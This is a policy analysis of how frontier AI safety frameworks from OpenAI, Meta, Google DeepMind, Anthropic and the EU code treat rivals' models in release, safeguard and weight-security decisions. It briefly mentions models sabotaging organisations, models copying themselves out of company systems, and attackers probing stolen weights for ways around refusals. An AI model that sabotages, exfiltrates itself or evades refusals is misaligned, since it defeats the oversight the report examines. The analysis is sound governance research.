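Brooks thinks OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because the model was behind the best closed models. He objects to what he sees as an emerging consensus of "open source behind the frontier, closed source at the cutting edge". He fears that everyone would then have to rent the most capable systems from a few companies.

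OpenAI's comparison argument tends to produce the pattern Brooks dislikes. A developer can use it only after others have released open models that are about as capable, so it can never justify releasing the first open model to reach a new level of capability. Anyone who wants open models at the frontier has to argue, as Brooks does, about who has the burden of proof.

Brooks's standard would be a useful check on rules based on guesswork. It works less well for an irreversible decision, because the most convincing evidence of harm would arrive after the weights had spread. He partly addresses this by proposing that governments, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release and a documented decision, which would produce at least some evidence in time. One of his premises has also become less plausible. He wrote that even the best models offered bad actors only negligible advantages,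 but a year later OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity.

### Releasing in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) instead places the burden of proof on the developer. It would allow an open release only with credible evidence that the developer can effectively mitigate the risks. The proposal, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, is dated six days before the gpt-oss release and was posted as a preprint in February 2026.

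Özcan and colleagues expect most models to pass safety tests and stay fully open. If a model exceeded defined safety thresholds but offered a clear scientific benefit, the developer could let credentialed researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. A wider group could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can experiment without holding the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers. They want government AI safety institutes to lead the work on thresholds and tests, so that each company doesn't invent its own.

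Under this scheme, a rival's release should not make a model eligible for a more open tier. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety rather than on factors such as precedent or commercial pressure. They are reacting to a situation where one company withholds a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similarly capable one after minimal evaluation.

In the middle tier, credentialed researchers who download the weights have a complete copy, so a single leak would turn a restricted release into an open one. Sandboxes avoid that risk but are less useful to researchers who need to examine a model's internals. Both approaches cost money to run, and Özcan and colleagues say developers committed to openness should be prepared to pay.

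Z.AI has since tried something similar. It let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model first, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, in which Z.AI describes its own conduct, presents this as an example for others. Under the framework, developers release green-zone models fully, release yellow-zone models in stages or to restricted groups, and suspend the release of red-zone models.

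Those zones depend on how dangerous a model is, but the framework decides how thoroughly to test a model by comparing it with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them gets the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them gets a simplified evaluation. This saves effort on models that add little. However, as the best closed models improve, a model of fixed ability qualifies for lighter testing even if it has become no safer. The framework partly guards against this by asking developers to review periodically whether accumulated capability gains call for a different threshold.

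### Later releases that reason the same way

At least one prominent open release of 2026 relied on a comparison like OpenAI's. On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg published an essay the same day criticising American "restrictions" that he said benefit "foreign labs".

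*Muse Glimmer 30B*, from Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running open models, reproduces Meta's model card. Meta did not consider the model "Frontier AI" under its safety framework because it is generally less capable than Meta's closed Muse Spark. Meta still assessed the model and rated its risk "moderate or lower" for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemistry and biology. It tested the model for chemistry and biology risks, and inferred the other two ratings from those of Muse Spark 1.0, which were the same.

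Meta compared Muse Glimmer's results with those of two open models of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, and a much larger one, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. On a test of virology troubleshooting, Muse Glimmer scored 37.0%, between Qwen's 33.7% and Gemma's 43.5%, while Kimi K3 scored 48.0%. Muse Glimmer beat both similarly sized models on two of the six tests and lost to Kimi K3 on all six. Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release".

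Like OpenAI, Meta had an argument that did not depend on rivals' models. It also tested its model against the specific obstacles that would stop a real attacker, and again rated the risk moderate or lower. But Meta based its conclusion about new threats directly on the comparison with other models. The card does not mention testing a version deliberately made more dangerous, as OpenAI did, and it refers readers to the Muse Spark safety report for the methods. The baseline had also advanced by a generation, from Kimi K2, which OpenAI cited, to Kimi K3, which Meta could cite a year later.

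Meta's next planned release would be harder to justify. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that the company promised on the same day to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Meta's July *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* states that without mitigations the company could not rule out "high risk" capabilities in either chemistry and biology or cybersecurity. Meta added several layers of protection, but anyone who downloads a model can remove or bypass many of these. Unless version 1.2 is less dangerous than its predecessor or has safeguards that survive modification, Meta could not make OpenAI's threshold argument for it and would have to rely much more heavily on what other open models can already do.

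## Meta's test of whether a model "uniquely enables" a catastrophe

Meta's safety policy included a comparison with other models eighteen months before the company released Muse Glimmer. Its first *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025) rates a model "critical", the highest risk level, only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. A rival's equally capable model could therefore keep Meta's model from being rated critical, so Meta would not have to meet the requirements for critical models. OpenAI's competitor clause, by contrast, affects only the safeguards, not a model's rating.

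### How Meta defined a critical model

Meta started from outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill. For each outcome, it described threat scenarios, which are essential parts of the route to it. In one, a small group without much training reliably carries out complex laboratory procedures. Meta's evaluators first checked whether a model had the abilities a scenario required. If it did, they assessed how much the model would contribute, and Meta assigned one of three levels.

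| Level | Meta's definition in 2025 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable any scenario | Do not release |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Release |

In an appendix, Meta described a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome. A model was critical if Meta determined that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Williams and colleagues conclude that marginal risk appears to be central to Meta's approach, but find it unclear how Meta applied the test.

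Meta's definitions did not clearly cover a model that could take an attacker all the way through a threat scenario when a rival's model could do the same. Meta's model would not be Critical, because the scenario would occur without it. Under a literal reading, it would not be High either, because High covered only models that do *not* enable a scenario. That leaves Moderate, and whether the model belonged there would depend on how Meta measured uplift. In Meta's description of uplift studies, the comparison group has textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". If those models included the rival's, the measured uplift would be close to zero, and Meta could release its own model as Moderate.

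Meta probably did not intend this. Elsewhere in the same document, it described testing whether a model "would enable" a scenario, without the word "uniquely". A sensible reviewer might have rated such a model High, but the written definitions did not require that rating.

A rival's model could also affect which dangers Meta considered. Meta included an outcome only if it was "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it with existing tools and resources, and said it might remove outcomes that stopped meeting its criteria. Once a rival's model had made an outcome possible, Meta could have argued that the outcome was no longer net new and dropped it. The Frontier Model Forum says its members' frameworks share a similar criterion, that a model must be more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". But its example of an existing tool is a search engine, which suggests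 a baseline without AI.

Meta attached none of the conditions that OpenAI placed on its clause, such as rigorous confirmation and public acknowledgement, though it would have had no lowered requirement to acknowledge. If OpenAI is unsure what rivals' models can do, it must keep its safeguards. The same uncertainty gave Meta less reason to call its own model critical, because it first had to determine that the scenario would not occur through anyone else's model. Meta also did not say whether its evaluators had to check how well a rival's model was protected, although any such comparison requires this check.

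### Microsoft's and Amazon's wording

Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in the same month as Meta, and Williams and colleagues quote the relevant passages from both. Microsoft considers a model's "marginal capability uplift" over available tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models", when it decides whether the model has a dangerous capability and at what level. So, like Meta, it compares its models with some that rivals have released while assigning the level. It is less clear how much the comparison counts, because it is one consideration in a broader assessment. Microsoft does not mention rivals' closed models, which might or might not count as available tools.

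Amazon's thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks concern "material uplift" beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Williams and colleagues say only that this might include other AI models. If Amazon had in mind things like search engines, a competitor's release would not affect its thresholds. Amazon is the least certain of the three cases. In Meta's case, the words "this particular model" make the comparison with other models hard to dispute, and the doubt is about how Meta carried it out.

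### When either of two models would be enough

Suppose developers A and B each have a model that could enable an attacker to complete a threat scenario without help from any other model. No third model can do this, and neither developer has safeguards that would prevent it. Each developer releases its model unless the model is uniquely enabling under Meta's test.

If both models are available, an attacker who could not use A's would use B's. The attack would occur without A's model, so A's model is not uniquely enabling. The same is true of B's. Both models pass, even though the attack would have been impossible if both developers had withheld their models. The two models together are uniquely enabling, but Meta's definition applies to only one model at a time.

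The result also depends on timing and on what each developer expects the other to do:

| Situation | Developer A | Developer B | Is the attack possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both decide at once, each expecting the other to release | Passes and releases | Passes and releases | Yes |
| Both decide at once, each expecting the other to withhold | Fails and withholds | Fails and withholds | No |
| A decides first, counting only models already available | Fails and withholds | Fails and withholds | No |
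| A decides first and releases without applying the test | Releases | Passes and releases | Yes |

In the first two rows, the developers have the same models, apply the test correctly and correctly predict each other's decisions, but the attack becomes possible in only one row because their expectations differ. In practice, A would have only a rough idea of B's plans. If A thought there was an 80% chance that B would release, then releasing its own model would raise the chance that the attack becomes possible from 80% to 100%. Those 20 percentage points could be a very large risk if the attack is biological, but Meta's definition gives no guidance on how to treat them, because it depends only on whether the scenario would occur.

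The test is more protective when developers decide one after another, because the first to reach a dangerous level of ability cannot cite another model that already enables the catastrophe. That protection ends once one developer, A, releases its model, whether because it has no such policy or because it underestimated the model. B's model then passes. If A later reviewed its release, it would find that B's model was available too, and B would find the same about A's, so the test would give neither a reason to withdraw. If A withdrew anyway, B's model would become uniquely enabling even though it had not changed.

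Someone defending Meta could reply that a developer should judge a decision by what that decision changes. If a rival has already published the weights of an equivalent model, the developer prevents no attacks by withholding its own, and it deprives people of whatever good the model would do in medicine or in finding software flaws. Meta could also say that it cannot make the rest of the industry stop.

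This is a good reply when B's release is permanent and attackers can use B's model as easily as A's. It is much weaker while B is still deciding whether to release, because A can influence B by announcing that it will hold back, or by agreeing with B that both will. Williams and colleagues describe how Meta's own decisions could influence rivals. Meta also weighed a model's benefits when deciding how to release models rated below critical, which may have inclined it towards lighter safeguards. Other companies that compare themselves with Meta could then have lowered theirs.

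The reply also concerns only whether to release a model. Meta used the same levels to decide who inside the company could work with a model and whether to stop developing it. A model placed below the critical level because of a rival's model would also have avoided that level's limits on access and development, even though what a rival sells to the public has little to do with whether Meta's staff should continue training a dangerous model, for example.

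### How some courts treat several sufficient causes

Courts face a similar problem when several companies could each say that a victim would have been harmed anyway. They ordinarily ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, which is close to what Meta asked about its models. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer.

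If one mine had protected him, he would still have been exposed at the other four, and two exposures are enough to cause the disease. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved him. At least four of the five would have had to take precautions to prevent the disease. Williams and colleagues say that courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each company liable, under doctrines that set aside the "but for" test when several parties contribute to a harm.

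They offer this as an analogy, say that a full legal analysis is beyond the scope of their brief, and cite no court that has applied such a doctrine to an AI developer. They have in mind situations where several models contribute to the harm of a single person, for example through sexual images made without consent.

The analogy fits the example of A and B less well. Each mine exposed the worker to asbestos, but an attacker who used only B's model got nothing from A. A is more like a sixth mine that would have hired the worker if the others had not, and it would be harder to hold A liable for that attack. If the attacker had used both models, A's position would be much closer to that of the mining companies, and A could not count on the defense that B's model would have been enough. So a developer that relies on Meta's reasoning may be right that its release made no difference and still face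 a lawsuit if its model was one of those the attacker used.

### What Meta changed in 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the 2025 document on 7 April 2026. Meta states in the change log that "substantially contribute to" has replaced "uniquely enable" as the primary standard for both the High and Critical levels. A model substantially contributes if it is "a material factor" in an outcome. A's and B's models would each be a material factor in an attack that used them, so both would count as at least High regardless of who released first, which removes most of the difficulty with the "uniquely enable" test.

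In the log, Meta gave no reason for the change. A day later, Meta called the new framework "more rigorous" in its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which did not mention the old test.

Meta also rewrote the "net new" criterion. An outcome now qualifies if people could not bring it about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so it is no longer excluded because a rival's model already enables it. Meta also now compares the cost and speed of an AI-assisted cyberattack with what would be feasible without frontier AI. In 2025, it used black-market prices as the baseline for some of these scenarios, which could fall as criminals adopted rivals' models.

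Some of the new thresholds are numerical and do not depend on competitors. In cybersecurity, a model counts as "moderate or lower" if, given ten attempts at each task, it solves fewer than 75% of the simple hacking challenges in every category. A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally High until Meta has tested it on harder tasks, such as breaking into a corporate-scale network from start to finish without setting off an alert. Meta also gives an example of safeguards it would accept for a model above the moderate level: safe responses to at least 80% of requests on a biological weapons test, and to at least 40% when testers use typical techniques for getting around refusals. The 40% threshold is low, since more than half of such attempts could succeed, but Meta could not lower it just because a rival was less careful.

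One part of the critical definition still uses "uniquely enable". Under it, a model is critical if its deployment could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta shortened its explanation of the term, keeping "essential controlling factor" and deleting the sentence about "this particular model". The remaining provision matters much less than the old one did, because a dangerous model that is not unique can still be High, and Meta must reduce a High model's risk to moderate before deploying it, just as it must for a critical one. A rival's model could still affect whether Meta has to meet the extra conditions on continuing development.

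Meta did not change its description of uplift studies, in which the comparison group still has access to "existing AI models". If it used such a study to decide whether a model substantially contributes to a scenario, a rival's equally helpful model could again make the contribution look small. Meta doesn't explain how this fits with the AI-free baseline it uses elsewhere in the document.

Meta softened the consequences on paper, from "stop development" to "develop with mitigations" and from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". The practical difference is probably smaller than the change in wording, because in 2025 Meta had already left itself free to proceed once it had found adequate safeguards.

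Meta's next major release, Muse Wonder, gives some indication of how it now treats a dangerous model. Meta introduced the series, its most capable to date, in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), Meta could not rule out that the model reached the High level for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards. With safeguards, it judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower. Meta therefore required safeguards because it was uncertain, whereas under the 2025 definition of critical, uncertainty would have counted against applying the label. OpenAI had treated one of its own products as High in biology since the summer of 2025, so Muse Wonder was probably not the only model with such abilities, but Meta still applied safeguards.

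Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) says that the company releases its most capable models in line with a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". It does not say whether this is a new policy or the April framework under a new name, so it is unclear whether the last "uniquely enable" provision is still in force.

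## Google DeepMind and the EU code on protecting model weights

A developer can also compare its model with other companies' models when it decides how well to guard the weights against theft. Google DeepMind's safety framework allows this, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers allows a narrower form. The reasoning is most convincing here, because someone who can download a good model for free has little to gain from stealing a worse one.

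### What a thief gains

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can run the model on his own hardware, where its developer cannot monitor him or block his account. He can also retrain it to stop refusing requests. But he could do all of this with an open-weight model too, so the theft adds risk only to the extent that the stolen model lets him do more than the best open-weight model does.

In the invented example from the first section, an attacker succeeds 10% of the time with the internet alone and 52% of the time with the developer's new model. Suppose that better security would cut the chance of theft from 10% a year to 1%. If there is no open model, a theft raises the thief's success rate by 42 points, so the security is worth 0.09 × 42, or about 3.8 points. If an open model already raises his success rate to 50%, the same security is worth 0.09 × 2, or about 0.2 points. If the open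 model is at least as good for every harmful purpose, the security does nothing to prevent this kind of misuse, but the developer still has to pay for it and accept slower research.

This comparison avoids most of the difficulties with OpenAI's competitor clause, because the developer can test an open model directly and doesn't have to find out how well a rival guards its weights. Anyone able to break into a leading AI company could presumably also find and run an open model.

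### How Google DeepMind's wording changed

According to Williams and colleagues, Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, made no comparison with competitors. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on other organisations in the field doing something similar. This made the whole framework conditional on what other companies did, even if their models were not comparable to Google's.

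The company dropped that sentence in September 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) still states that some safeguards would effectively reduce risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. It also allows comparisons with particular models, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still allows them. Version 3.1 came out on 17 April 2026 and was still the newest on Google DeepMind's list in late July.

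Google DeepMind calls its main capability thresholds critical capability levels. For misuse, it measures how much harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI, so a rival's release cannot keep a Google model below a threshold. It recommends a security level for each threshold, using a scale developed at RAND. For dangerous abilities in biology, hacking and manipulation, Google DeepMind now recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Its examples include background checks for staff with sensitive access and a team that can respond to incidents at any hour. The company recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams.

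Google may adjust these recommendations if, for example, a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". Its reason, as in the argument above, is that higher security would then bring little benefit. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not require itself to confirm the comparison rigorously or to announce any resulting change.

The phrase "publicly available" could also cover more than open-weight models. A model that customers use through a website is publicly available in one sense, but its weights are secret. Under another, broader passage, Google can accept its security as adequate if it matches or exceeds that of "other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles", whether or not those models are public.

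The argument about theft does not work if the other model is closed, because a thief still has to steal it. Suppose two companies have equally capable closed models, and thieves have a 10% chance each year of stealing one and a 1% chance of stealing the other. If the thefts are independent, the probability that thieves get at least one model is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99, or about 11%. If the more careful company relaxes its security to match its rival's, the probability rises to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If the rival's model were open-weight, thieves could already get the capability, so the careful company would not make that more likely by relaxing its security.

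By the same numbers, one company's strong security lowers the probability from 19% to 11% even though its rival does nothing. This counts against Google's statement that its recommended levels "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". One company's security would help less in a field with many careless companies, and not at all once one of them had published its weights.

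Google also compares itself with rivals when it decides how to protect a model against misuse by its users. It considers whether another company's public model has reached the same threshold with less effective safeguards. If one has, Google reasons that releasing its own model is "less likely to materially increase risk". This comparison is one of five factors in the assessment, which also include how well Google's safeguards work and how widely it will release the model. The comparison resembles OpenAI's routine review of other companies' deployments, and Google doesn't have to announce that it affected a decision. Google leaves this factor out when it assesses safeguards for models that could speed up AI research or escape human control.

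The 2026 version is stricter than its predecessor in one respect. In 2025, Google introduced its conditions for accepting a risk with "if, for example", which left room for accepting it on other grounds. Google has since deleted "for example", but it still decides for itself whether a risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes the higher security standard but objects that the framework does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

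### The EU code's security exemption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives these developers a way to show that they comply. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups listed on its Safety and Security chapter. Signing is voluntary, and developers can show compliance by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding information or recalling a model.

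In Commitment 6 of the chapter, signatories promise adequate security for their models and the infrastructure that holds them. At a minimum, they must plan for threats from insiders and from outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The commitment also stops applying once the developer publishes the model's weights.

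This exemption is narrower than Google's provisions. A rival's closed model never counts, however badly the rival guards it. An open model that is only equal doesn't count either, although a thief would gain nothing by stealing the developer's own model. The developer also can't cite one open model that is better at biology and another that is better at hacking, because a single open model has to be superior.

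But the exemption frees a model's developer from all of Commitment 6, including the requirements to protect against sabotage by insiders, tampering with training data and models that copy themselves out of the company's systems. The argument about theft does not justify dropping these safeguards. A saboteur who secretly alters a model used by thousands of businesses, for example, can do harm that he could not do by downloading another model. Google's provisions have the same weakness, since its security levels are meant to prevent unauthorised modification as well as theft.

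The code still requires the developer of an exempt model to judge all the model's systemic risks acceptable before going ahead, and it lists poor infrastructure security as a possible source of risk. A regulator could therefore object to an exempt model with no protection against sabotage, but would have to rely on this general duty instead of the specific measures in Commitment 6.

### Comparison with a model known to be safe

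The code also lets a developer do less testing and reporting for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Here the other model has to be safe, whereas under a competitor clause it has to be poorly protected. The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, and the reference model must meet three conditions:

- It has gone through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has received the report. A model that was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 does not need this assessment.
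- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code presumes this for the developer's own models. It presumes it for another company's model only if the developer has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen. It must score no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences that do not materially raise the risk. It also must not differ in any known way, including in its safeguards, that would foreseeably raise the risk materially. If the developer is unsure, it must leave a wide enough safety margin.

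A developer that meets these conditions can skip independent outside evaluations for that risk. It also does not have to give outside researchers free access to the model for testing after release. It must explain to the AI Office why the comparison is justified, and it must still apply appropriate safeguards. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

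The provision mainly helps a company that releases several sizes of the same model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku as an example. If Anthropic shows that Opus, the largest, is safe, it has little extra to do for the smaller two, provided it protects them in a similar way.

A rival's closed model would rarely qualify as a reference, because the developer would not have its weights. A rival's careless release would be hard to qualify under the third condition. Even if it did qualify, the developer could not use it to justify weaker safeguards than the rival's. The exception for older models may be a loophole, because a developer could choose an open model from early 2025 that nobody had assessed under the code. But the new model could not score higher than the old one, which rules out any model near today's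 frontier.

### What the code leaves open about safeguards

Williams and colleagues conclude that the EU rules appear to permit comparison with open models for security, but they find it less clear whether a developer may compare itself with competitors when choosing safeguards against misuse. One of them, Markus Anderljung, helped draft the code as a vice-chair, so the uncertainty probably doesn't come only from outsiders misreading it.

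There is a good case that the code does not allow developers to judge a model by how much risk it adds to rivals' models. The drafters included an exemption in the commitment on security but not in Commitment 5, which covers safeguards such as refusals and monitoring. Developers also have to show that the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and a rival's carelessness does not obviously reduce those risks. The tiers that signatories use to judge a risk must be defined at least partly by the model's own capabilities.

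However, signatories write their own criteria for what is acceptable. The code also suggests that they gather information about the capabilities of other models on the market, and they must take what they gather into account. A developer could use this information to argue that its model adds little to the probability of an attack because attackers already have an alternative. The chapter does not expressly forbid this argument.

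The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also depends on how a model compares with others, because the risk has to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On a literal reading, an unchanged model could stop having such capabilities as competitors improve, even if it could still help someone build a weapon.

The question matters in practice because Google, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, does not appear to have written a separate framework for regulators, as *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out. Google therefore probably meets its regulatory obligations with the same document that lets it consider rivals' weaker safeguards. The AI Office could settle the question by issuing guidance, which signatories must follow when interpreting the chapter.

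### Which capabilities to compare

The code does not explain how to decide that one model's capabilities are inferior to another's. An invented set of test scores shows why this is a problem:

| Dangerous ability | Closed model | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 40 | 58 |
| Hacking | 71 | 55 |
| Speeding up AI research | 45 | 52 |
| Average | 52 | 55 |

The closed model is worse on average, so a developer might claim the exemption. But a thief who wanted to attack computer networks would gain 16 points by stealing it. The argument about theft holds only if the open model is at least as good at every harmful task a thief might want to do.

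The code's drafters asked signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks. That favours requiring the closed model to be inferior in every dangerous ability. The rules on similarly safe models explicitly require this for benchmark scores, but Commitment 6 does not, though the drafters could easily have included it. Google's wording handles this example somewhat better, because the closed model's hacking ability is "meaningfully different" from what is publicly available.

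### What else the weights are worth

Test scores measure what a model can do today, but a thief may also want to learn how it was designed, and the weights reveal much of that. They do not directly reveal the training data or methods, though a thief with enough access to copy the weights might take those as well. If a small closed model had an unusually efficient design, a competitor or a government could learn from it how to build a stronger model, even if better models were already available to download. The code treats such knowledge as important, since it asks developers to tell the AI Office about new designs that greatly improve efficiency.

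An attacker can also use a stolen model to help attack the version that customers use. He can search his own copy for ways around its refusals as often as he likes without anyone noticing, then try the successful ones on the original.

The thief may also be able to improve the model. He could improve an open model in the same way, so this alone doesn't defeat the argument, but it is a bigger concern for models still in training. A half-trained model may be weaker than the best open one and so appear exempt, but a thief with enough computing power could finish training it and end up with a model better than any open one. A developer that secured its model only after it overtook the open ones would also have no protection against a theft just before then. For models that are not exempt, the code deals with this by requiring security goals to reflect "current and expected capabilities". The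 exemption refers to capabilities but doesn't mention expected ones.

### How soon the exemption arrives

A newly released frontier model is usually better than any open model, so its developer has to wait for open models to catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag in 2026 at about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for two models on cyber tasks. By these estimates, if a company released a leading model in January, an open model would match it between May and August.

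These estimates are only a rough guide to when the exemption would apply. The open model has to surpass the closed one, which takes longer than matching it. The lag may be longer for some dangerous abilities than for others, particularly if open developers filter their training data. It would also grow if the leading open developers started withholding their best models. A company therefore has to check that a suitable model has appeared before it cuts security, rather than scheduling the cut for May.

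Four months is also long enough for a theft to do serious damage. An attacker who stole a model with new hacking abilities in its first week could use it before software companies had fixed the flaws it found. The argument about theft does not justify weaker security during that time. A company might still be tempted to accept it if a security measure would take six months to install but seemed likely to be needed for only four.

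The exemption probably does little to help a company at the frontier. By the time an open model has overtaken the company's January release, the company is likely to have a newer model that still needs protection, often in the same data centres and with the same staff. The exemption helps a company more if its best model is already behind the open ones, because it may never have to meet Commitment 6. Such a company would still need strong security before a later model took the lead, and might have to build it from scratch.

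## Anthropic's change from an exception to separate reports of overall and marginal risk

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made allowance for rivals in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, before OpenAI, Meta or Google DeepMind did in theirs. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, and a rival's carelessness could at most justify an exception. It has since dropped that general promise and now commits to delaying its models only in a few situations, which depend on what its rivals are doing.

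### The exceptions of 2023 and 2024

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would have consulted governments first. The exception was meant for cases where AI could help stop the threat, and it hardly depended on how much risk Anthropic's own model would add.

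The second version, which Anthropic lists as effective from 15 October 2024, justified the exception differently in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world, because the extra risk attributable to Anthropic "would be small". The other developer no longer had to be a rogue state. OpenAI's 2025 clause is stricter about timing, because it applies only once the rival has the dangerous system.

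Anthropic promised that if it used the exception in the footnote, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and make a serious effort to persuade the American government to regulate. OpenAI later promised a public acknowledgement too, but did not promise to push for regulation.

These were exceptions to a strict rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". If Anthropic could not build the safeguards in time, it would have to stop.

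### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

The rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Everyone might be safer if all developers held back, but a developer that does so alone may achieve little or make matters worse.

Anthropic argued that because total risk depends on several developers, a pause by one of them could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused. If one developer paused to build better safeguards while the others continued without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research and to benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

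Anthropic's claim that stopping might increase the risk is bolder than the one behind OpenAI's clause, which is that weakening its safeguards might add little risk. Suppose that Anthropic's continued work raises the chance of a catastrophe by r, through misuse or failures of its own models, and lowers it by b, through safety research, the example it sets and its influence on regulation. Continuing makes the world safer if b is larger than r. If r is 0.2 percentage points and b is 0.5, for instance, a pause would raise the chance by 0.3 points.

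Nobody has measured r or b, and b is harder to measure. Uplift studies provide some evidence about r, at least for misuse, but no comparable experiment shows how much safer the world is because a particular company is at the frontier. Any developer can claim to be more responsible than its competitors, and if five sincerely believe it, all five will continue, even though at most one can be right. Also, r should include the effect on rivals' pace, since each stronger model Anthropic releases gives them a reason to hurry.

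The argument also depends on how long the pause lasts. A company that stopped training larger models could still study the ones it had, publish the results and talk to governments. Its research would become less relevant as rivals pulled ahead, so it might lose most of its influence during a two-year pause, but probably not during a two-month one.

The argument is much weaker still when rivals are also slowing down. In August 2026, while OpenAI was delaying Astra, Anthropic disclosed an internal model stronger than any it had released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes an AI analyst, ChrisGPT, who thought that if everyone else slowed down, Anthropic's refusal to commit to an internal pause would probably let it reach artificial general intelligence first. This is one commentator's guess, but the situation it describes is the opposite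 of the one Anthropic used to justify the rewrite.

A better defence of the change is that the old promise was never as firm as it looked. Anthropic could revise the policy at any time, and it had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. People who treated the promise as binding were relying on a commitment Anthropic might well have abandoned once it became hard to keep. Because of that warning, Anthropic's statement in version 3.0 that the old policy applied "without regard to" other developers is too strong.

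A strict promise to halt can also distort the tests that would trigger it. If a company must halt when its model crosses a threshold, while competitors carry on, everyone involved is under pressure to find that the model hasn't crossed it. Without the automatic halt, evaluators can report a crossing more freely, but the finding has fewer consequences. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what Anthropic put in place of the halt.

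### What Anthropic plans to do alone

Anthropic now separates what it expects to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for every frontier developer. It sets out both for each of four capability thresholds, as they stand in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July:

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
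|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its current ASL-3 protections or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise governments on detecting such threats early | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, which probably requires security at about RAND's level 4 |
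| Sabotage an organisation that relies on it heavily | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
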